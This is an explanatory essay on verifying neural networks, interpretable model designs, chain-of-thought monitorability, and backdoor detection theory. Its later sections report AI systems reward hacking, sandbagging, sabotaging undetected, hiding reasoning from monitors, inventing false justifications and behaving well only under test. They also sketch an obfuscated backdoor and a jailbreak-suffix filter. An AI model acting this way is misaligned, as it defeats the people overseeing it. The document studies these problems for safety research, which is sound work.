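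The question becomes decidable if the input length is limited or the numbers inside the network have a fixed number of bits, as they do in practice. But *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proved that emptiness and equivalence are then EXPSPACE-complete, so every algorithm for them needs exponential memory on some transformers. A finite automaton can recognise the same inputs as such a transformer, and emptiness is easy to decide for automata. The automaton may have to be doubly exponentially larger, though, so converting the transformer into one doesn't help.

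These results are about a single pass through the network. A language model that generates text runs the network again for each token and reads what it has written so far, so it can use the text as a Turing machine uses its tape. Each new token can record one step of the machine: the symbol it writes, the direction it moves and its next state. The network can then use attention to find the latest token that wrote to a given cell of the tape, which shows what the cell contains. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers used this way are Turing-complete, assuming unlimited length and precision. A real model can reread only a limited amount of text, but an agent that stores notes in files can get around this limit. A proof about one pass therefore doesn't establish what the model will do over many passes.

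### Interval bounds on a network with two neurons

The cheapest way to check a network is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of each input and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, much as the eBPF verifier does for registers. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1:

```
h1 = relu(x)
h2 = relu(-x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The output y is the absolute value of x, and x lies between −1 and 1, so y never exceeds 1. Suppose we want to prove that y stays below 1.5. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1. The checker adds these ranges and finds only that y lies between 0 and 2. It rejects the network, which is safe, because the ranges don't show that h1 and h2 can never both be 1.

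One remedy is to split the region. If x is between −1 and 0, then h1 is 0 and y is at most 1. The same bound holds for x between 0 and 1. Splitting always works eventually for a ReLU network, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a line instead of a constant. When x is between −1 and 1, h1 is at most (x + 1)/2 and h2 is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so h1 + h2 is at most 1. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP 2026, combines linear bounds with splitting.

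We can also change the network. This version needs one more neuron:

```
y = 1 - relu(1 - h1 - h2)
```

This network computes the same function for every x between −1 and 1, but interval bounds now put 1 − h1 − h2 between −1 and 1. Relu turns this range into 0 to 1, so y lies between 0 and 1. These bounds are enough to prove the condition, so whether a network passes depends on how it computes a function as well as on which function it computes.

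### Networks with a property built in

In some applications, increasing an input should never decrease the output. For example, databases use networks to predict how many rows a query will return, and a broader query shouldn't get a lower prediction. VNN-COMP includes networks that have to meet this condition but aren't designed to guarantee it, so the verification tools have to check it.

A designer can guarantee that a network's output never falls when an input rises by allowing no negative weights. Raising an input then never lowers any of the weighted sums, and ReLU never reverses their order. Such a network is also easy to verify. If each input is limited to a range, the output is lowest when all the inputs are at their lowest and highest when all are at their highest, so two runs of the network give exact bounds. However, a ReLU network without negative weights can compute only functions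 whose slope never decreases. Designers need other activation functions to represent a quantity that rises and then levels off.

A different kind of design limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. A network is 1-Lipschitz if the outputs for any two inputs are never farther apart than the inputs are. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, and so is a layer whose weights only rotate or reflect its input.

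Such a network can certify its own answers. Suppose it gives a photo a score of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", with all the other scores lower. If the output moves by a distance d, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 × d. The gap here is 0.5, so the label can't change unless the photo moves by at least 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that this certificate takes only one run of the network.

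*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing exactly how much an ordinary network can magnify a change is NP-hard. Multiplying the limits of its layers is easy but usually gives a figure that is far too high. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the product is 1,024, even if no change is magnified by all ten.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the layers within their limit. The first adds a penalty during training, which pulls the weights towards the limit but may leave them slightly outside it. The second uses a fixed formula to convert any numbers the training produces into permitted weights. The third changes the training algorithm so that each step leads from one permitted set of weights to another.

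A certificate shows that a network's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If the network confidently labels a photo of a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on similar photos.

Standard attention layers are not Lipschitz, because they multiply the input by weights that depend on the input. Researchers have designed Lipschitz replacements, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified for input changes as large as those withstood by convolutional networks, an older design for images.

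### Training networks to pass the checker

Developers can also train a network so that a checker is more likely to succeed, instead of building in a property. Ordinary training reduces the network's errors on examples. Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each example and trains on the changed version. This makes attacks harder but proves nothing, because the search may miss a worse change. Certified training uses interval bounds to compute an upper limit on the error across all allowed changes to an example, and reduces that limit.

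In practice, simple intervals work best for training, even though other methods give tighter bounds. A likely reason, cited in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), is that tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes them harder to optimise.

Their method, AD-CERT, combines the two kinds of training. A second network learns from an adversarially trained teacher network to give the teacher's answers even on attacked images, while also reducing the limit on its own error computed from interval bounds. Putting less weight on the intervals raises accuracy. It also raises the number of images with a proof, up to a point after which the proofs start to fail.

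Melis and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. Each photo has 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test photos that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test photos for which a verifier proves that the network correctly labels the photo and every permitted altered version of it.

| Permitted change to each colour value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
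|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Adversarially trained teacher | 88.67% | About 0% |
| 2 steps | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| 8 steps | Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | About 0% |
| 8 steps | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| 8 steps | SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz design | 54.84% | 40.39% |

A network trained only for accuracy gets about 95% of these photos right, so certification reduces accuracy a lot, particularly for larger changes. Some of the loss comes from adversarial training, which already lowers the teacher's accuracy.

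Melis and colleagues tried to verify only ten photos for each teacher and gave up on each photo after 1,000 seconds, so the zeros don't mean that the teacher is easy to fool. A strong set of attacks failed on 72.41% of the photos for the two-step teacher, so its true robustness lies between 0 and 72.41%. For the AD-CERT network it lies between 65.08% and 68.39%, a range of about three percentage points. The teacher may well be more robust than the AD-CERT network, but we can't tell because its range is so wide.

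Published figures in this field are probably too high. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that researchers commonly choose training settings using the same photos on which they then report results. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate photos to choose the settings, every method they tested did worse, and they concluded that earlier evaluations substantially overstated how well these methods work. They also found little progress on larger changes since the first interval methods. Verification remains slow. It took 1,311 hours for one method's networks at two steps, though shortening the time limit for each photo from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which settings came out best.

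Networks that are 1-Lipschitz by design don't need this verification step, and some are now much larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained one with 256 million parameters that reaches 85.0% standard accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 512 million parameters and additional computer-generated training images, the accuracies rise to 92.7% and 81.7%.

This guarantee, however, limits the total distance between two photos. A single colour value can change by 36 steps, but if all the values change equally, each can change by only about 0.65 steps. AD-CERT's guarantee covers changes of two steps in every value at once, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. On ImageNet, which has larger photos and 1,000 categories, a network of two billion parameters reached 57.0% standard and 41.2% certified accuracy, while the best unrestricted networks get about 90%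 right.

### Whether interval-checkable networks can compute everything

Interval-checkable networks can approximate any continuous function on a box of inputs as closely as desired, so the loss of accuracy doesn't come from a limit on what they can compute. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020), by Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev, proves a stronger result about the interval bounds themselves. For any such function f and any tolerance, such as 0.01, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every smaller box of inputs are within that tolerance of the true lowest and highest values of f there.

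Interval-checkable networks thus differ from total languages, each of which leaves out some computable function entirely. If a correct and stable way of labelling photos exists, some network can match it almost exactly and also pass the interval check.

The theorem doesn't give a practical way to find that network. The proof divides the inputs into a fine grid and adds up many small bumps, each affecting only a few neighbouring cells. With ten divisions for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values, the grid would have 10^3,072 cells.

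A fast general method for converting networks probably doesn't exist either. Suppose such a method could turn any network into an interval-checkable network that approximates it to within 0.2. We could apply it to the network built above from a logical formula, whose highest output is 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 if not. The interval check would then give an upper bound of at least 0.8 if the formula has a solution and at most 0.2 if not. Since the check is also fast, this would be a fast way to solve an NP-complete problem. Zi Wang and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2022).

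Training is also difficult because developers have only examples of the function f, and their training algorithm may not find the best network. Better training could therefore shrink the gap on CIFAR-10, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

Another approach uses a network only to produce a simpler model. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network that has already been trained to control a system or play a game. The tree chooses an action by making a series of comparisons, such as whether a pole is leaning more than two degrees to the right.

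If the tree is trained only on the network's own games, a small mistake can take it into situations that the network never reached. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation, adds these examples to the training data and trains a new tree. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would have serious consequences.

A decision tree is easier to verify than a neural network because its comparisons divide the possible inputs into regions, and it takes the same action throughout each region. A solver can check each region if it has a formula for how the system moves. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Each tree performed as well as the network it had learned from.

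The proofs don't depend on the network, so nobody needs to understand it, but they do depend on the formula for the system's motion. These tasks also have only a few meaningful inputs, such as positions and speeds. A small tree would perform poorly at classifying photos from thousands of separate colour values.

### The sizes of networks in VNN-COMP

Ladner and colleagues list 25 benchmarks for the 2026 competition. These five show the range:

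| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifying photos with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying photos | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16 | Classifying larger photos | 138 million | 150,528 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a question about it is to answer. Some of the questions about VGG16 allow changes to only one pixel, so they don't cover most of the network's behaviour, while others allow changes to every pixel. An ACAS Xu network is about 10,000 times smaller, but the questions about it cover large regions of possible inputs, and in 2017 some runs took days or never finished. The 2026 tools had just under two minutes for each question.

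The transformers are tiny because attention is hard to bound. They have two or three layers, and a language model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 90,000 times larger. The transformers' designers also replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The transformers label only about 60% of the CIFAR-10 photos correctly.

### What people have proved about language models

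Nobody appears to have proved that a large language model never gives dangerous advice or always follows a given instruction. A few properties follow from the design. Each pass through the network halts, the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1, and in most models later tokens can't affect predictions at earlier positions. These properties hold for any weights, so they don't distinguish a well-behaved model from a harmful one.

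Proofs about learned behaviour exist only for much smaller transformers. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024), for example, proved lower bounds on how often small transformers correctly pick the largest of a few numbers.

The safeNLP benchmark comes closer to a safety property of a chatbot. One of its two networks recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network classifies. The designers rephrased each sentence in several ways and found the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The tools must then prove that the network classifies everything in the box correctly. But the proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new way of asking the same question may produce a list outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

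Another guarantee covers a filter that screens requests to a language model. Attackers sometimes add a meaningless string to the end of a harmful request so that the filter no longer recognises it. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed running the filter on the full request, then again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a fixed number such as 20. They reject the request if the filter flags any of these versions. If the added string is no longer than 20 tokens, one version is the harmful request without it, so the request is rejected whenever the filter recognises that version. The proof works for any filter, however large. It doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise even without an added string, and checking 21 versions of every harmless request creates more chances for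 a false alarm.

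## Models built so that people can read them

Because proofs about large language models are scarce, some researchers restrict models with the more modest goal of letting people follow how a model arrives at its output.

Understanding a computation is different from proving something about it. People can understand every line of the Goldbach program without knowing whether it ever stops, and they can rely on the machine-checked proof of xv6 without reading it. Understanding helps people predict what a model will do, find its mistakes and correct them. But a person's explanation of a model can be wrong or incomplete, and no checker will reject it, so predictions based on it still need testing.

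### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to thousands of others. Most neurons respond to a confusing mixture of things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models with so few connections that this spreading becomes difficult.

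The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and are trained on Python code. After each training step, the training program keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to 0. It keeps fewer and fewer weights during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the parts of a model that perform each of 20 simple tasks. In each task, the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. A search algorithm removes as many parts as it can while the model still does the task well. It removes a part by freezing the part's output at its average over the training data, so that the output no longer depends on the input. The parts that remain form a circuit. When Gao and colleagues instead removed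 only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

### Two circuits in a weight-sparse model

The circuit that closes quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. In simplified form, it computes this:

```
detector = high at an opening quotation mark, low elsewhere
kind     = positive at a double mark, negative at a single one
answer   = average of kind, mostly from where detector is high
```

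An early layer computes `detector` and `kind` at each position in the text. A later attention layer uses `detector` to find the opening quotation mark and copies `kind` from there to the end of the text. The model writes a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

Another circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in a text of 10 tokens but only 0.02 in a text of 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They could also make the model write two brackets after a simple list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment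 before the list. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

This is good evidence that they understood the circuit, because they predicted errors that the original task didn't contain. It isn't a proof about the model, because they tested the circuits on examples, and some parts respond to other things in ordinary code. They also acknowledge that freezing parts at their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the full model does.

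### What sparsity costs

Circuits in the sparse models are about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

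The biggest obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce this gap, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ordinary models.

Explaining circuits also takes human effort. Researchers explained three by hand, and each took about a day, even though they had chosen ones that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and reports success in explaining a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. Weights that equal 0 need no explanation, so counting them would make the models look more readable than they are.

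Sparse models could also help people study ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with an ordinary model and added small translators between their layers. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A second experiment, on a different task, had a weaker effect. To save computation, Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse models of narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

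### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each neuron represents a concept that people can name. For example, a program that classifies restaurant reviews might first score each review for "good food", "friendly staff" and "long wait", then classify it using only those scores. People can see which concepts mattered and correct wrong scores. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models that classify or generate text, and reports that the method can handle classification datasets of more than 500,000 examples.

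A concept's neuron may represent more than the concept's name describes. A score of 0.81 for "good food" might mean that the review is enthusiastic, while the last digit might depend on the reviewer's spelling. Later layers can use this extra information even though none of the named concepts covers it. Researchers call this leakage, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites several papers on how to measure or prevent it.

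The AI company Guide Labs has built a much larger model of this kind. The company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a layer of readable concepts that every prediction must pass through. According to the company's *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and performs comparably to models trained on two to seven times as much data. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. These claims come from the developer, which has not released its training code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

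Guide Labs' documentation for the software also lists, alongside the concepts, a small correction term that could carry unnamed information. An anonymous forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that the named concepts may not cause the model's decisions. Guide Labs gives examples in which suppressing an unwanted concept removed it from the output, so at least some concepts have an effect. The post also says that the concept layer comes just before the output. If so, people can see which concepts led to a token, but not how the many earlier layers produced those concepts.

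### Written reasoning as a restriction on the architecture

Most leading language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use monitors, usually other language models, to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons why this monitoring can work.

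Models often write down their reasoning out of habit, even when they could do without it. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Further training could change this habit.

The other reason models write out their reasoning is that the transformer's restricted design sometimes forces them to. Within a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. It can get back to the bottom only as a token that the model has written. A calculation that needs a million steps in sequence doesn't fit into one pass through the layers, so the model has to write down some intermediate results.

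Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough, and that people can understand it by default. The architecture supports only the first claim, because whether people can understand the chain of thought depends on training. Models tend to use words as people do because they learn from text people wrote, but nothing in the architecture forces them to keep doing so.

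### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much sequential computation a model can do between readable points. It treats the computation as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest path, so operations that can run at the same time don't add to the depth.

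Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

| Part | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply relu | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds, apply relu | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds | 3 |

The total is 9. Adding four numbers takes two rounds because the first two and the last two can be added at the same time.

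Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one within a size limit. Without that limit, a gigantic table of all inputs and outputs would make every function look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function within the size limit gives an upper bound on the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that computes such a bound from a network's code in seconds. Like a sound type checker, the program is conservative, so its bound can be too high but never too low. Its bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher than those the researchers worked out by hand.

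Opaque serial depth is then the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. For the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, it is at most 11,662 if every token counts as readable. Other designs can have far greater depth. Here L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the number of values in each layer's output:

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most like |
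|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes hidden values from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden values for N steps | N × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

If the Gemma model fed its hidden values back to the first layer for 1,000 steps instead of writing tokens, the limit would rise to nearly 12 million.

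Much depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that people can apply before training starts. Tokens count if the model first learned their meanings from material that people can understand, and if developers haven't added new kinds of output or trained the model to use tokens as a code for hidden values. For an ordinary transformer, the depth is then roughly:

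```
L × (4 × log2 D + log2 T + 17)
```

With 100 layers, 8,192 values and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the number of values adds only 400, so models of this kind can grow much larger without becoming much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning whose depth exceeds 17,000.

Their rule is simple because it ignores whether anyone can understand the text. If further training turns a chain of thought into gibberish, the measured depth stays the same. The measure can also overstate depth. Sheffield and colleagues consider the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long sequences of very small calculations.

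A low depth guarantees that calculations longer than that depth allows pass through tokens. But thousands of operations in sequence, with a huge number in parallel, leave plenty of room for unwritten reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported in March 2026 that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being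 detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI adds that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitors. It found no messages hidden in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The lower number is reassuring only if the monitors caught a similar share of each model's misbehaviour.

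The architecture may be partly responsible. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its data through the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, and developers can easily add more loops. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation, so companies have a strong commercial reason to use them.

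Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping. According to Sheffield and colleagues, he also said that its current models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. They point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. They consider greater depth a plausible cause of the decline, but public evidence isn't enough to confirm or rule this out.

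Depth is probably not the only cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without writing. Models can gain more control over what they write through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and through training on text from other models. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. A limit on depth can't fully prevent this, because a better-trained network can do more with the same number of steps.

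Both measures are indirect. The Russian magazine Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitors. It also describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor, so developers can keep some readability if they are willing to use the extra computation it needs.

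### Why readable text need not match the computation

A model's written reasoning can help it reach an answer and still omit most of what determined that answer. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* describes a thought experiment from researchers at Bar-Ilan University. A person works on a problem at a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can write only one word each time. The words help the person solve the problem, but they don't record the thinking between them. A language model likewise makes a full pass through its layers for every token, and the token preserves very little of that computation.

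Experiments show that models don't always mention important influences on their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic gave models test questions along with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often invented justifications for those answers.

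The low percentages may overstate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations counted as unfaithful were faithful by other measures.

A misleading explanation can also make a monitor worse. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only Astra's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. According to Exame, OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference. Other researchers have found that reading the chain of thought sometimes helps, so the effect seems to depend on the task and the monitor.

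This makes it risky to judge a chain of thought by how sensible it looks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade legibility (how easy the text is to follow) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). These grades can reveal gibberish and missing steps, but an invented justification that is clear and complete could score well on both.

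Developers may be able to train models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. Monitoring improved in all three tested models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor. In other models, the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. But a justification invented to support an answer also carries information about that answer, so a high reward doesn't establish that the text gives the model's real reasons.

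## Hidden behaviour in the worst case, and explanations produced during training

If a model can invent a convincing justification, people who read its reasoning may miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Tests can miss such behaviour too. For example, an AI system might learn to recognise when people are testing it and cooperate only then, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Some researchers look for methods that would work even in such cases.

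### Proposals and counterexamples

Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that does theoretical research on AI alignment. In *My research methodology* he describes alternating between proposing a way to train an AI system and looking for a plausible story in which that method produces a badly misaligned system. He adds details to the story until he either finds a contradiction or is convinced that the rest could be filled in consistently with everything he knows about the world. If the story holds up, he looks for a new method or a new assumption.

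Suppose developers reward a system for behaving well in a million tests. It could learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. The developers could make the tests more realistic, but the system might then behave well until it sees a cue they can't fake, such as news of an event that hasn't happened yet.

This is similar to asking for a checker that works on every program. Rice's theorem is proved by constructing, for any proposed checker, a program that it gets wrong, and Christiano's stories are likewise counterexamples to proposed methods. But a story has to describe a system that training could plausibly produce, while the proof can use any program. The proposer may also change how the system is trained, instead of only inspecting the result. Undecidability therefore doesn't settle whether a suitable method exists.

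Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which he could think of no plausible story of failure. Even that would not prove that the method works, because someone else might think of a story he had missed. This approach lets researchers work on simple, extreme cases without knowing what future AI systems will look like.

### The backdoor game

A backdoor is a change to a program that alters its behaviour on a secret input, called the trigger, and almost nowhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors as a simplified mathematical version of deceptive alignment. They define a game about a class of functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1:

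1. The attacker chooses a normal function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but the probability that it differs on a random input must be at most ε.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender gets f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which case it is.

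A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

The defender gets an input as well as a function because the task could be hopeless without the input. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that nobody can efficiently detect from the model alone.

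The order of the steps also matters. For the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input, attackers who saw the trigger before choosing f could choose an f that returns 1 on the trigger and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would get a function that returns 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated random input, so no strategy could do better than guessing.

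### Defence with unlimited time

Some classes of functions leave an attacker few usable triggers. Suppose every function in the class only tests whether a number exceeds some threshold. An attacker who may change at most 1% of the answers can move the threshold past only 1% of the inputs in either direction, so the attacker can change the answer on a randomly chosen trigger at most 2% of the time.

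In general, how much an attacker can hide depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of answers. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold function accepts the smaller of two numbers and rejects the larger. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited time can win with probability approaching 1 if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

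The winning strategy is to relearn the function from examples. The defender looks at the given function's answers on a small random sample and uses them to predict its answer on the given input. Because f* rarely differs from f, the sample probably contains no changed answers, so the defender is predicting f's answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

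### Why general circuits resist efficient defence

A Boolean circuit is a finite arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates with no loops, so it always halts. The class of circuits with R-bit descriptions has at most 2^R members, so its VC dimension is at most R. A defender with unlimited time therefore wins almost every game in which the attacker may change only one answer in 2^n.

Under two cryptographic assumptions, a defender limited to polynomial time cannot do noticeably better than guessing. One assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers can use such functions to build a function F(K, x) whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't have the secret key K. They can also "puncture" K at a chosen input, which produces a key that gives the right output for every other input but reveals nothing useful about the output at the chosen one.

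The other assumption is that there is an efficient method for obfuscating circuits, which means rewriting them to hide how they work. For any two circuits of the same size that behave identically, the method must make it impossible to tell efficiently which one was rewritten. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such a method in 2021 from well-studied assumptions.

The attacker obfuscates both of these functions:

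```
def f(x):
    return F(K, x)

def f_star(x):
    if x == TRIGGER:
        return WRONG_BIT           # the opposite of F(K, TRIGGER)
    return F(PUNCTURED_K, x)
```

We can show that the defender can't distinguish them by using a third function that is the same as `f_star` except that it stores the correct bit. This third function behaves exactly like `f`, so obfuscation hides any difference between those two. It differs from `f_star` only in the stored bit, and nobody who has only the punctured key can efficiently tell whether that bit is right. If the defender could distinguish `f` from `f_star`, one of these two claims would be false.

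The defender's task is decidable, because the defender could try every possible key K until one reproduced nearly all the answers, then use it to check the given input. But a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, which is too many to try. Guaranteeing that a system halts, or even that it runs quickly, therefore doesn't make it feasible to find hidden behaviour.

Anyone with the original key K can easily detect the trigger by computing F(K, x) and comparing. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in some looser sense. They hope developers could then use their knowledge of the training process much as one could use K here.

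### Why decision trees are easier to defend

Decision trees, which VIPER extracts from neural networks, are easy to defend if their inputs are strings of bits and every input is equally likely. The tree checks one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender follows the given input to its leaf and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep. This takes about as long as running the tree once.

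Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth d in the normal tree and at depth e in the backdoored one. The two paths check at most d + e different bits. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least 1/2^(d+e) of all inputs. If the attacker may change at most one answer in 2^60, then d + e must be at least 60, so at least one of the two leaves has a depth of 30 or more.

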